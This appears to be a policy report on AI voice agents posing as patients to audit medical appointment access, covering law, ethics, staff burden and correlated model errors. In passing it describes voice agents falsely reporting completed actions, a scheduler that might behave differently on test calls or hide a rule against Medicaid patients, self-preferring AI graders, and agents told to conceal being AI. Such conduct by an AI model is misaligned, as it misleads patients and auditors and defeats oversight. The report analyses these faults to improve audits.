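Older laws on automated calls may be more of an obstacle because some are not limited to sales calls. California generally requires a live person to introduce a prerecorded message, say who is calling and ask whether the listener is willing to hear it. Since 2025, that person must also disclose if the message uses an artificial voice. It is unclear whether this law covers an AI caller, because speech generated during a conversation may not count as "prerecorded". Indiana has a similar restriction on automated messages, which a federal appeals court upheld in 2017 after a political group challenged it.

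Some states also require telemarketers to identify themselves within the first 10 to 30 seconds, according to National Law Review. An audit call is not telemarketing if it sells nothing, but the contractor should also avoid using the calls for any sales purpose, such as finding customers for scheduling software.

### Recording and transcription

Federal law allows a person to record their own telephone call without telling the other side, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. California, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania, Washington and several other states generally require everyone's consent to record a private call. Some of these laws protect only conversations that people reasonably expect to be confidential.

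A state's recording law can apply to auditors who call from another state. In 2006, the California Supreme Court applied California's law to a brokerage that had recorded calls with Californian clients from its office in Georgia. A contractor in a state that allows secret recording could therefore face a claim from a clinic in Los Angeles. California allows damages of $5,000 per violation, ten times the basic amount under the TCPA.

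Human auditors can take notes instead of recording a call, but an AI voice agent has to capture the receptionist's speech to answer it. The argument that the software is not recording is stronger if it deletes the audio immediately after processing each sentence than if it saves the file. Keeping a word-for-word transcript but no audio falls between these two cases, and no known decision settles whether it counts as recording.

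Calling a solo therapist's mobile is again a harder case, because California separately bans recording calls that involve a mobile or cordless phone unless everyone consents, even if the conversation is not confidential. In 2021, the state's supreme court held that this ban applies to the people on the call as well as to outside eavesdroppers.

The voice software vendor may create a further risk. In Ambriz v. Google (2025), callers sued over an AI service that businesses used in their call centers. A federal court in California let the case proceed, partly because Google allegedly could use the calls for its own purposes. An audit team could reduce this risk with a contract that bars the vendor from keeping the audio or training its models on it.

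Many phone trees already announce that a call may be recorded. This helps the auditor argue that staff did not expect a confidential conversation, but staff may have agreed only to being recorded by their employer. A synthetic caller could announce that it is recording, although a real patient would not. In states that require everyone's consent, the safest covert design keeps only the disposition code, the date and a brief summary, which leaves reviewers with less evidence to check the code.

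### Caller ID and blocked calls

The TCPA bans misleading caller ID only if the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. An auditor that rents a local number and displays it correctly falsifies nothing, even if its staff work in another state. Displaying a number that belongs to someone else would be riskier. An auditor could deny any harmful intent, but penalties can reach $10,000 per violation, and a rented number serves the same purpose.

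Call blocking may be a bigger problem. The FCC lets phone companies block calls that reasonable analysis identifies as unwanted, and thousands of short calls from a few numbers could look like a robocall campaign. The audit might then record an office as unreachable when the phone never rang there. Phone companies that block calls must provide a contact for complaints about calls blocked by mistake. An auditor could also check for blocking throughout the survey by using its numbers to call phones it controls.

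Proposed caller-ID rules could affect both human and AI callers. The FCC's October 2025 proposals include a "call branding" plan, under which phone companies would show more reliable information about who is calling. If an office saw the survey company's verified name, the caller could no longer pass for a patient. *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026) describes a separate April proposal to make phone companies vet the customers who place calls. That rule would interfere less with an audit, because the contractor can identify itself to its phone company without revealing the test to the office.

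### Agencies and their contractors

Many of the TCPA's restrictions apply to a "person", and federal communications law's general definition of that word does not mention governments. In 2020, the FCC concluded that federal and state agencies are not persons when they call on official business, but that local governments and government contractors are. A state agency that made the calls itself would therefore have the best claim to be exempt from the consent rules, though courts may now decide for themselves whether the FCC was right. It is less clear whether the agency would also be exempt from the identification duty.

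This exemption is of little use for the Medicaid surveys, because the federal rule requires the caller to be independent of the state's Medicaid agency. Most states will probably choose a private contractor, which the FCC counts as a person. A public university might be both independent of the Medicaid agency and part of the state, but its status under the TCPA could vary by state.

Contractors can sometimes share the government's immunity from suit. In Cunningham v. General Dynamics Information Technology (2018), a federal appeals court granted immunity to a company that had made automated calls about health insurance for CMS. The agency had authorized the campaign and supplied the script and the list of numbers, and the company had followed its instructions. In Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez (2016), the Supreme Court ruled that a contractor loses this immunity if it both breaks the law and ignores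 the government's instructions.

The marketplace surveys differ from the Cunningham case because the insurer chooses and pays the contractor, and the contractor would struggle to show that the government had told it to use an AI voice. For a state Medicaid survey, the contract could specify synthetic callers and approve the script, which would strengthen the case for immunity. It is uncertain whether courts would protect a state's contractor in the same way.

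Universities and journalists get no general exemption from the consent or identification rules. Nonprofit status helps a university only when it calls residential lines, and approval by a research-ethics board does not waive the TCPA. Journalists could raise a free-speech defense, but the Supreme Court left the restriction on calls to mobiles in force in 2020, when it struck out an exception for collecting government debts.

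### The European Union and Australia

The EU's AI Act addresses machines that pose as people more directly. Under Article 50, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people to inform them, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to delay parts of the act covered high-risk systems and the marking of AI-generated content, but not this duty. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

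The voice agent in the Guinness price survey called pubs before the duty applied, and it confirmed that it was an AI only if staff asked. That disclosure would now come too late in calls to pubs in the Republic of Ireland. The law may differ in Northern Ireland, which is outside the EU.

Article 50 exempts some systems that the law authorizes for detecting or investigating crimes, but an ordinary access audit is not a criminal investigation. The act also excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university might claim this exclusion for an agent it built only for a study. The claim would be weaker for a commercial agent or a regulator's routine survey, and no known decision applies the exclusion to covert calls.

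Callers in Australia generally have to disclose before a conversation begins that they want to record it, according to the ADM+S Centre, a research center there. An AI "real estate assistant" that phoned an Australian radio host did not at first reveal that it was an AI or that it was recording. Jean Burgess, a professor at the center, notes that developers can instruct such agents to stay in role, so they may not identify themselves clearly even when asked. A covert audit would be easier to defend in Australia if the software kept no recording, though whether a live transcript counts as a recording would still matter.

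### Who may use a synthetic secret shopper

The table covers undisclosed AI calls to US medical offices under the TCPA. State laws on recording and automated calls may add further limits.

| Caller | Settled | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| Federal or state regulator | The FCC does not count these agencies as persons when they call on official business | Whether courts will agree, and whether an agency can omit its name |
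| State's Medicaid contractor | The FCC counts it as a person, so it has no automatic exemption | Whether it shares the state's immunity if the state orders AI calls |
| Insurer's contractor | It needs no consent for an ordinary business landline but does for a mobile, and the rule requires it to identify itself | Whether a clause in a network contract is valid consent, and whether a conversation counts as a "message" |
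| University | Research has no general exemption | Whether a public university counts as part of the state |
| Journalist | The press has no general exemption | Whether an agent that gives the journalist's own name and number meets the identification rule |

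## Deception and the burden on clinics

Even a lawful audit deceives people at work and uses their time without asking. Physicians objected to this long before AI could make the calls, and in 2011 their objections helped stop a federal audit of access to primary care.

### The federal plan of 2011

In *Agency Information Collection Request; 60-Day Public Comment Request*, published on April 28, 2011, the Department of Health and Human Services described a plan to have callers phone 4,185 primary care offices in nine states and pose as new patients. Each office would get one call from someone claiming private insurance and one from someone claiming public insurance. At 465 offices, a third caller would explain the study and ask openly about new patients and waiting times, to test whether the mystery calls gave accurate results.

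Fiegl (2011), in *Why HHS abandoned "mystery shopper" study*, puts the study's cost at $347,000 and describes the objections to it. In one script, the caller had a fever and was coughing up blood. Glen Stream, president-elect of the American Academy of Family Physicians, pointed out that staff would probably send such a caller to urgent care instead of booking a visit. He suggested simply asking physicians whether they took publicly insured patients. A leader of the American Medical Association (AMA) said the calls would "tell us what we already know". Michael Burgess, a physician and Republican congressman, warned that the calls would drive more doctors away from public insurance.

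The comment period ended on June 27, the day The New York Times put the plan on its front page, and HHS dropped the plan the next day. HHS said in a statement that "now is not the time" for the project, as quoted in Government Executive's *HHS calls off 'mystery shopper' program to investigate doctors* (2011). It denied that politics influenced the decision, although it had already signed a contract with a research center, according to California Healthline's *Unsolved Mystery*. Some physicians' groups saw a missed opportunity. Stream himself had expected the data to confirm a shortage of doctors, and his medical group occasionally hired mystery shoppers.

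Existing research only partly supported the complaint that everyone already knew the answer. A study published that June had found that specialists' offices in Illinois turned away 65.6% of children with public insurance and about 10% of those with private insurance, but HHS wanted to compare primary care in nine states.

Secret shopping continued without the federal study. In 2022, 28 states reported using it to monitor Medicaid plans, according to the National Health Law Program. The marketplace surveys are already larger than the project HHS abandoned. CMS expects 155 insurers to run them. If each surveyed 138 clinicians in primary care and 138 in behavioral health, they would complete about 43,000 surveys a year, compared with the 8,370 mystery calls in the 2011 plan.

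### The case for deceiving staff

In *Simulated Patient Studies*, Rhodes and Miller (2012) examined the abandoned plan. They argue that researchers may deceive staff without their consent if the study is minimally intrusive, keeps its data confidential, poses minimal risk and burden, and could produce knowledge of value to society. The need for consent grows as researchers interact more with the people they study.

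Mark Hall, a professor of law and public health, says in Relias Media's *"Mystery patient" research* that a phone call to the front desk involves much less interaction than a fake patient in the examination room. Some earlier opposition concerned visits by fake patients. In 2008 the AMA's ethics council asked delegates to endorse secret shoppers, and more than 12 doctors testified against the proposal, according to KFF Health News' *American Medical Association Members Say 'Secret Shoppers' Should Not Be Used*. One objection was that fake patients could get in the way of care for real ones. The AMA postponed its decision.

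Michelle Meyer, a legal scholar and bioethicist whom Relias Media also interviewed, argues that health professionals' job is to serve patients, so studying whether they do so imposes less on them than medical research imposes on a patient. This argument is stronger for a physician who chooses which insurance to accept than for a receptionist who has to follow that choice.

The case for deception also depends on the lack of an adequate alternative. Offices tend to overstate their capacity when surveyed openly. Patient surveys have different faults, as Rhodes argued in a 2011 article summarized in Penn Medicine's *"Mystery Shopper" Studies*. Patients may misremember how hard it was to get an appointment, and researchers can't control for how often they called back or how well they spoke English. These reasons justify deception for measuring appointment offers and wait times, but hardly for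 checking an address, which staff would probably give to a caller who disclosed the audit.

### Conditions that ethics boards attach

US rules on research with people let an ethics board waive consent if a study poses minimal risk, would be impracticable if consent were required, and does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Rankin and colleagues say many secret-shopper studies qualify for an exemption from full review, but they still advise researchers to keep calls short, book no real appointments and avoid naming the medical practices, which never agreed to take part.

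Researchers have protected offices in several ways. For *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior*, they gave each clinic a number and destroyed the sheet that linked numbers to addresses. For *The Quality of Counseling for Headache OTC Medications in German Community Pharmacies*, they did not seek consent but told every selected pharmacy by letter beforehand that visits would take place in 2020, without giving dates or scenarios. Two ethics committees waived consent for *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India*, partly because the doctors met one another at association meetings, so asking them could have exposed the actors.

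Regulators can't keep offices anonymous in the same way. Under the Medicaid rule, a plan has 30 calendar days to correct each directory error the survey finds, so the plan has to know which clinician the error concerns. A regulator could still withhold the receptionist's name and the transcript. A survey that only checks compliance may not count as research, in which case no ethics board has to review it. The regulator would then need to write the protections into the contract.

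### What changes when the caller is a machine

A human secret shopper deceives the receptionist about the patient, and an AI caller also deceives the receptionist about whether the caller is human. Meyer defends the first deception as necessary for meaningful data, but her defense does not automatically cover the second, because a person could make the same call.

The main reasons to use a machine are lower cost and more uniform calls. These reasons best justify the second deception, that the caller is human, when the audit is very large and its question is important enough to warrant so many calls.

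The second deception may harm receptionists, even though their work is the same and the patient is fictitious either way. A receptionist who has comforted a worried caller may feel worse on learning that the caller was software. No known study has asked medical office staff about this.

The nearest evidence is a 2021 survey of 100 dental staff in Western Australia about covert studies in general, reported in *Exploring the usability of simulated patient methodology in dental clinics* (Liyange, Low and colleagues, 2024). Of these staff, 42% were supportive, 40% neutral and 17% concerned. Only six were receptionists, and the researchers recruited through social media, so the results may not represent the people who would take the calls.

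Rhodes and Miller's point about interaction suggests a practical limit. Asking for an appointment date takes little of a scheduler's time, but discussing symptoms with a nurse takes up clinical time. A synthetic caller should therefore end the call if staff transfer it to a clinician. It should also hang up if the receptionist mentions an emergency, as a considerate human caller would.

Cheaper calls give auditors less reason to limit how many they make. At the wage used earlier, ten minutes of a human caller's time costs the auditor $6.60, and five minutes of a receptionist's time costs the office $3.30. If software makes the call for 75 cents, the office bears more than four times the auditor's cost. An auditor that considers only its own budget will make more calls than the data are worth. It could pay each office $3.30 after the survey, and the total of $4.05 would still be less than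 the $6.60 for a human caller.

### Staff time and lost appointments

HHS assumed in 2011 that each call would take five minutes of staff time, or 698 hours for the 8,370 mystery calls. The assumption seems reasonable. In the survey by Liyange and colleagues, 82% of dental staff said that a telephone conversation to assess a patient lasted five minutes or less on average. The table applies it to larger audits, with staff time valued at $39.56 an hour:

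| Calls answered | Staff time | Value of staff time | Margin of error for a 50% offer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83 hours | $3,300 | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | 833 hours | $33,000 | ±1.0 point |
| 100,000 | 8,333 hours | $330,000 | ±0.3 points |

The largest audit would occupy about four full-time workers for a year. Its last 90,000 calls would take 7,500 hours and reduce the margin of error by only 0.7 percentage points, even if the calls were independent. To justify those calls, an auditor would need a purpose beyond a more precise national average, such as reporting separate results for each county.

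The burden on each office depends on how many offices share the calls. A total of 100,000 calls would take ten minutes from each office if spread across 50,000 offices, but more than four hours from each if spread across 2,000.

Audit calls also do more harm when the phone is busy. Suppose one receptionist handles nine calls an hour, averaging five minutes each. If calls arrive at random, vary in length and nobody hangs up while waiting, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 15 minutes. One more call an hour raises it to 25. At an office with three calls an hour, the extra call raises the average wait from less than two minutes to two and a half. Auditors could avoid busy hours, but they would then miss the delays patients face during them.

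Held appointments can displace patients directly. If half of 100,000 calls led to an offer and the agent mistakenly left 2% of the offered slots booked, 1,000 appointments could go unused, which is 500 hours of clinicians' time at 30 minutes each. An uncancelled booking could also lengthen the wait recorded on the audit's second call.

If a later review of a call shows that the agent booked an appointment, a person should cancel it the same day. Auditors should start with small batches of calls because faulty software can repeat a mistake on every call, whereas one human caller's mistake affects few offices.

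### Several auditors calling the same offices

CMS allows three attempts per clinician in each insurer's survey but does not limit the total number of calls to an office. Under CMS's sampling table, an insurer with 110 therapists must survey at least 62. A therapist who belongs to five such networks can expect about 2.8 surveys a year. If each network had only ten therapists, every insurer would have to survey them all, and the therapist would get five. The required surveys therefore burden clinicians in small networks most, and those networks are likely to be in places with few clinicians.

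These numbers are modest, but voluntary calls could soon exceed them. If ten vendors each phoned an office once a month to check directory entries, staff would spend ten hours a year on 120 calls. Researchers and journalists could add more, and the callers might not know about one another.

Burgess's fear that audits would drive doctors away from public insurance has only indirect support. Gainwell Technologies' *Reducing Administrative Burden Raises Medicaid Provider Satisfaction by 50%, New Study Finds* (2026) reports a survey of more than 300 providers, in which those dissatisfied with Medicaid's administrative processes were 2.4 times more likely to limit the number of Medicaid patients they accept. The announcement concerns enrollment, credentialing and claims, not audit calls, and Gainwell sells software for those processes. Dissatisfied providers may also have other reasons for limiting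 Medicaid patients, such as low payment.

### Patients who use synthetic voices

Some people who cannot speak clearly make calls with a device that reads their typed words aloud. Others may have an AI assistant phone for them. If audits are frequent, staff could learn that a call in a synthetic voice usually isn't for a real patient.

Suppose an office gets five calls a month from patients who use a synthetic voice. If audits add 20 calls a month that staff recognize as synthetic, only one in five synthetic-voice calls will come from a patient. A receptionist who starts hanging up on these calls will turn away people who may have no other way to phone. Users of speech devices are especially at risk because they often pause to type, and a long pause is one of the signs of a machine.

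Meyer responds to the general worry about distrust by saying that staff can remember that audits are meant to improve care. But this doesn't help a receptionist decide whether a particular caller is real. Madson and colleagues cite laboratory experiments called trust games, in which deception did surprisingly little damage to trust, especially when it seemed benevolent. A receptionist who has lost time to several fake patients may be less forgiving. No known study has measured whether audits lead offices to give worse service to patients who use synthetic voices.

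### Shared results, caps and registers

Sharing results would save the most time on directory facts. In five states, 22% to 41% of in-network maternity providers had wrong contact details, depending on the insurer, according to TechTarget's *OIG*, an article on a federal inspector general's report. One call to find the right number could correct several directories. If five insurers each survey 62 of the same 110 therapists, they complete 310 surveys. A single open survey could cover all 110 therapists and every plan with about a third as many calls.

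Results on appointment offers and wait times are harder for insurers to share. A secret shopper can plausibly have only one insurance plan, and an office may accept one plan and refuse another, so insurers would still need separate calls to measure offers and waits for each plan.

A cap on answered calls would protect each office directly, but it could distort the sample when many clinicians share a scheduling center. Suppose an audit selects 40 clinicians who share one phone line, and a cap of four calls a month allows only 20 calls in five months. Leaving out the other 20 clinicians would give the center too little weight. The auditor could instead choose 20 at random and count each result twice, though this would make the estimates less precise. The cap should apply to the phone number, because the same staff answer for all 40 clinicians, and it should cover calls from all auditors combined.

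Someone would have to count the audit calls, which auditors could report to a confidential register. A public version could list each audit's sponsor, purpose, approximate period and contact for complaints. The German pharmacies' letter shows that researchers can give notice without revealing dates. But notice may change how offices behave, and the 2011 plan shows that publicity can stop an audit before it starts.

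Telling offices afterwards carries less risk to the data. In the Australian dental survey, 68% of staff wanted an explanation after the scenario ended. Auditors would do better to wait until all the calls are over, so that staff don't recognize the next one. A two-minute phone explanation for each of 100,000 calls would take another 3,300 hours of staff time, so a written notice with the office's own results would be less of a burden.

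The most persuasive reply to the complaint about burden is that patients need information they can't get elsewhere. HealthDay's *Looking For A New Family Physician?* (2026) describes a secret-shopper study of nearly 800 clinics in four cities. About 97% of clinics in Los Angeles accepted new Medicare patients, but only 35% did in Portland, Oregon, where the wait was about two months. Policymakers can use city averages like these to see where the shortage is worst, but they don't help a patient in Portland choose which clinic to call. Researchers can't publish that information if they follow the practice of not naming offices. The study was also small enough for people to make the calls.

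Patients benefit more directly when an insurer corrects its directory, and so do offices, because they get fewer misdirected calls. If a correction prevents two three-minute calls, it saves the office more time than the five minutes the audit took. But in the Pennsylvania follow-up, at least 40% of the faulty listings were still wrong after about a year and a half. Calling the same offices every month would be hard to justify if insurers left the errors in place.

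## AI callers testing AI schedulers and the faults they both miss

Audit calls take less staff time when software answers the phone. An AI scheduler can take many calls at once, so a test call doesn't keep a patient waiting. Auditors can also repeat a call far more often than they could with a receptionist who might recognize the story. But synthetic callers and AI schedulers may run on similar speech and language models, and an audit can then miss the faults they have in common. No known audit of access to care has used a synthetic caller to test an AI scheduler, so the evidence comes from one practice's account of its own system, tests of voice agents in other settings, and studies of errors that language models share.

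### An AI scheduler in a neurology practice

Espinosa, Espinosa and Espinosa (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice*, describe an AI system at their three-neurologist practice in Boca Raton, Florida. Since March 2026, the system, Freed Front Desk, has been the first to answer all of the practice's 400 to 500 daily calls. It asks for the caller's name, date of birth, contact details, insurance and reason for calling. It answers routine questions from a knowledge base of 21 entries on topics such as accepted insurance plans and Medicaid eligibility. It sends urgent and complicated calls to staff, along with any caller who asks for a person.

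The practice's backlog of unresolved messages fell from more than 500 to fewer than 10, but Espinosa and colleagues did not measure how often the system made mistakes or whether new patients' requests led to visits. They counted only 5,484 calls and message threads in 86 days, about 64 a day, and did not explain why this is so far below the number of daily calls.

The system had no connection to the practice's medical records, so staff completed the bookings later. A secret shopper could therefore answer every question and still end the call without an appointment date, and the auditor would have to decide how to code that call. Test calls would also still create work for staff, since twenty fictitious requests a day would add almost a third to the 64 that the system logged.

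Other systems book appointments during the call. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, describe one from their company, Hippocratic AI, that can query the scheduling software to confirm that a booking exists. The company reports that booking errors fell from 13.7% with the main language model alone to 0.1% with the full system of checks.

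### One rule for hundreds of offices

A receptionist's answer may depend on mood, experience or how busy the desk is, while an AI scheduler follows its settings. A vendor may give hundreds of offices the same settings. If a default setting wrongly rejects a Medicaid plan, every office that keeps the default will reject the plan.

Calls to those offices are then far from independent. If 300 offices use one vendor's scheduler and the correlation between their results is 0.5, they give about as much information as two independent offices, according to the design effect formula used earlier for callers' voices. Auditors should find out which product answers calls at each office, where they can, and report results by product as well as by insurer.

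One software update can also change the scheduler at all the offices overnight. A marketplace survey that runs from January to May could mix results from two versions of the same scheduler without anyone noticing. Auditors could watch for such changes by making the same small set of calls every week. If an update cut the offer rate for Medicaid callers from 60% to 30%, about 40 calls before it and 40 after would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

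A single call would not be enough, because the same system can handle the same request differently each time. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) had a simulated customer make 100 difficult calls about utility bills to each of 14 voice agents, and repeated every call three times. The median agent completed 45 of the 100 tasks on some attempts but not on others. Background noise changed between attempts, so chance doesn't explain all of this variation.

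### Finding a hidden insurance rule

Suppose an office's AI scheduler has an undisclosed instruction to show Medicaid patients only part of the calendar. In an office with human staff, an auditor would normally make two calls at least two weeks apart, one as a Medicaid patient and one as a privately insured patient. If only the privately insured caller got a timely date, the cause might be a rule, a different receptionist or a fuller calendar.

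With an AI scheduler, the auditor can call as a privately insured patient and as a Medicaid patient minutes apart, and repeat the pair many times. If the scheduler offers timely appointments to 90% of privately insured callers and 60% of Medicaid callers, 29 calls for each type of insurance give an 80% chance of detecting the gap at that one office. An audit with one pair per office can detect such a gap only across many offices, and can't identify which offices have it.

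Further calls can narrow down the cause. The auditor might say "Medicaid" in some calls and give only the name of the managed care plan in others. If the scheduler rejects one wording and accepts the other, it may be failing to recognize the plan rather than applying a restriction. Receptionists in the audit that Melgoza and colleagues observed also had trouble recognizing plan names.

A gap between plans doesn't prove misconduct, because an office may openly decline Medicaid. The result is troubling mainly if the insurer's directory lists the office as accepting it. The auditor also has to assume that the scheduler treats test calls like any others, but a vendor could make it treat them differently. Paired calls reveal only faults that affect one plan more than the other, so a scheduler that fails patients on both plans equally often will look fair.

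### How often models make the same mistakes

Errors are correlated when two AI systems tend to make mistakes on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies.

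Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so models that both err are more likely to give the same one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in tests of 38 models on ten benchmarks and still found more shared wrong answers than chance would produce.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much such correlation reduces the number of independent votes in a panel of models. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The nine votes were therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes under the design effect formula.

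Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of models, though people share errors too.

These tests used written questions. They make it plausible that an AI caller, an AI scheduler and an AI grader would miss some of the same faults in telephone calls, but they don't show how many. The shared errors could come from speech recognition, from assumptions built into the language models, or from the grading of the call.

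### Speech that is too easy to recognize

An AI scheduler may fail patients by mishearing them, but an AI caller with a clear synthetic voice will seldom trigger that fault. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a speech recognizer got 2.1% of words wrong in synthetic children's speech and 16.4% in recordings of real children.

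For *Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, 2026), researchers made synthetic copies of 507 recordings of people reading Turkish sentences and calculated how many randomly drawn real recordings would estimate a speech recognizer's error rate as accurately as the copies did. Copies in one speech engine's stock voice were only as accurate as about nine real recordings. The best copies, which cloned each speaker's voice and added the sound quality of the original recording, were as accurate as 70 to 122, depending on the recognizers used. Results varied widely between speech engines, and the study did not test conversations.

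Real calls also contain other people's voices. In the utility-billing test, agents completed 38.7% of calls with no background noise, 27.4% with café chatter and 8.6% with a television playing. Some agents answered the television as though the customer had spoken. Street noise did no measurable harm. The tasks were hard, and the researchers had left noise reduction off for some agents, so a well-configured AI scheduler might do better. But test calls from a synthetic caller with no background noise won't reveal the problem.

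*Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026) reports that, even in clear recordings of people reading aloud, speech recognizers missed 1.5% of common words but 32.9% of very rare ones. Many surnames are rare words. If the scheduler records a surname wrongly and reads it back, the synthetic caller's recognizer may not detect the error, and the caller would then confirm the wrong name. A patient would be more likely to notice the error.

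### Unequal treatment of accents and voices

Speech systems also work better for some people than for others. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) found that recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM all handled less common vowel pronunciations poorly. Some errors occurred when speakers shortened the consonants at the end of a word, so that "next" became "neck". This could matter to a patient asking for the next available appointment. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) tested software that transcribes sounds instead of words. It reports higher error rates for Latino and Asian speakers in one collection of recordings, but little consistent difference between men and women.

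Accents affect some voice agents more than others. *τ-Voice* reports that when retail callers had more varied accents instead of clear American voices, the share of tasks completed fell from 48% to 30% for xAI's agent, from 71% to 60% for OpenAI's and from 45% to 44% for Google's. The accents were synthesized, so the losses with real speakers could be larger or smaller.

A model that processes sound directly may also respond to the voice itself. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, gave eight audio models matched recordings of men and women saying the same words, then asked which of two occupations or traits fitted the speaker. Several models favored stereotypical answers, such as "lawyer" for a man and "legal assistant" for a woman, while three showed no significant bias. For nearly all the models, voices produced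 stronger stereotypes than the same words in writing with a man's or woman's name attached.

In a smaller test, Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, put 40 questions to three speech models in 12 synthetic voices. Between 15% and 33% of the answers strayed from the question, depending on the model and the voice's accent and gender, but these differences could have been due to chance. Neither study involved booking appointments, so it's unknown whether an AI scheduler would offer later dates to callers with some voices.

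An audit that uses one standard voice can't find unequal treatment. Suppose an AI scheduler fails 20% of patients with a certain accent and 4% of everyone else. If a quarter of patients have the accent, the scheduler fails 8% of all patients, but an audit using a voice without the accent would find a failure rate of only 4%.

### Assumptions the two systems share

AI callers can miss a scheduler's faults even when both systems recognize every word correctly. For example, a scheduler might offer "next Thursday" on a Monday, meaning the Thursday of the following week. A synthetic caller built on the same language model may interpret the phrase the same way and record the right date, while some patients would arrive a week early. Synthetic callers also tend to state their request and insurance in the orderly way that a scheduler handles best, as simulated customers did in the comparisons with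 people.

Using a different kind of voice agent doesn't necessarily help. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared a speech model that takes in audio directly with a pipeline that transcribes the speech first, both using the language model Llama 3.1. When both put a news item in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In 81% of these shared errors, the transcription was correct, so the fault lay in the language model. Another speech model agreed less closely with its matching pipeline, so the result doesn't apply to every design.

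A synthetic caller may also accept a false assurance. In the utility-billing test, the simulated customer treated its requests as resolved in 2,072 calls, but 54.2% of those calls had failed. For example, an agent could say it had recorded a payment when it had not. *τ-Voice* describes a similar case, in which an agent said it had updated a shipping address but had changed nothing.

Human secret shoppers have the same weakness as AI callers, because they hang up without booking. If a scheduler offers a slot that isn't in the calendar, either kind of caller will record an offer. To find the error, the office or its vendor would have to compare the offered dates with the calendar, as Hippocratic AI's system does with bookings.

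### The model that grades the call

After the call, another language model may read the transcript and assign the disposition code. If it misinterprets the call in the same way as the scheduler, it will accept the mistake. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers to mark another's. Wrong answers counted as correct whenever both models gave the same one, so the marking overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the marking model.

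Graders may also favor text that resembles their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from four families answered 620 questions from physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight models showed this bias, which ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 places. It was weaker, at 0.53 to 0.62 places on average, when the models ranked conversations with simulated patients. Removing the scoring criteria didn't reduce the bias. A blind review by physicians was unfinished, so the study doesn't show which rankings were medically right.

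Other results suggest that the bias depends on the task. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had ten models judge sets of story requirements that models had picked from a shared list, so writing style could not reveal who had picked them. The self-preference disappeared when the sets were unlabeled. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, also reports no strong self-preference among its graders.

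A transcript contains the scheduler's own wording, so style could influence the grader. The risk is greatest when the grader has to judge something like whether the scheduler was helpful, or interpret a vague reply such as "someone will call you to confirm", and smaller when it only has to find a date. Meyer and colleagues gave their AI grader specific facts and amounts to check, and its verdicts matched those of an ordinary program on 99.1% of 744 checks. Both methods could still be wrong on the same check.

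### How an 8% failure rate becomes 1%

Suppose an AI scheduler fails 8% of real patients who should have received an appointment. Three-quarters of those failures come from speech that the synthetic caller never produces, such as strong accents, long hesitations or a television in the room. The AI grader misses half of the rest. In 1,000 calls, the numbers would be:

| Stage | Failures per 1,000 calls |
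|---|---|
| Failures with real patients | 80 |
| Failures that the synthetic caller also triggers | 20 |
| Failures that the grader recognizes | 10 |

The audit therefore reports a failure rate of 1%. In general, if f is the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the synthetic caller can't trigger and g the share of the remaining failures that the grader misses:

reported failure rate = f(1 − s)(1 − g) = 0.08 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.01

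Making more calls doesn't correct bias. With 100,000 calls, the margin of error is only about 0.06 percentage points, but the estimate is still close to 1%.

The formula assumes that the synthetic caller causes no failures of its own. But two AI systems can fail to communicate where a patient would have managed, as happened when the agent for the Guinness price index reached a hotel's automated phone system. If the caller caused another 2% of calls to fail, the audit would report 3%. That is closer to 8%, but the vendor would learn nothing from the extra failures about the 60 missing ones.

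### What the remedies recover

An auditor could add a second AI grader and count a failure if either grader finds one. If each grader misses half of the failures and their errors are independent, together they miss a quarter. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli found, they miss about 35%. The table compares this with other remedies, assuming that human graders find nine in ten failures and that recorded human speech triggers half of the 60 failures that the synthetic voice can't.

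| Audit design | Failures triggered per 1,000 calls | Share that graders find | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original audit, with any number of calls | 20 | 50% | 1.0% |
| Second AI grader, correlated errors | 20 | 65% | 1.3% |
| Second AI grader, independent errors | 20 | 75% | 1.5% |
| Human graders | 20 | 90% | 1.8% |
| Recorded human speech, one AI grader | 50 | 50% | 2.5% |
| Recorded human speech and human graders | 50 | 90% | 4.5% |

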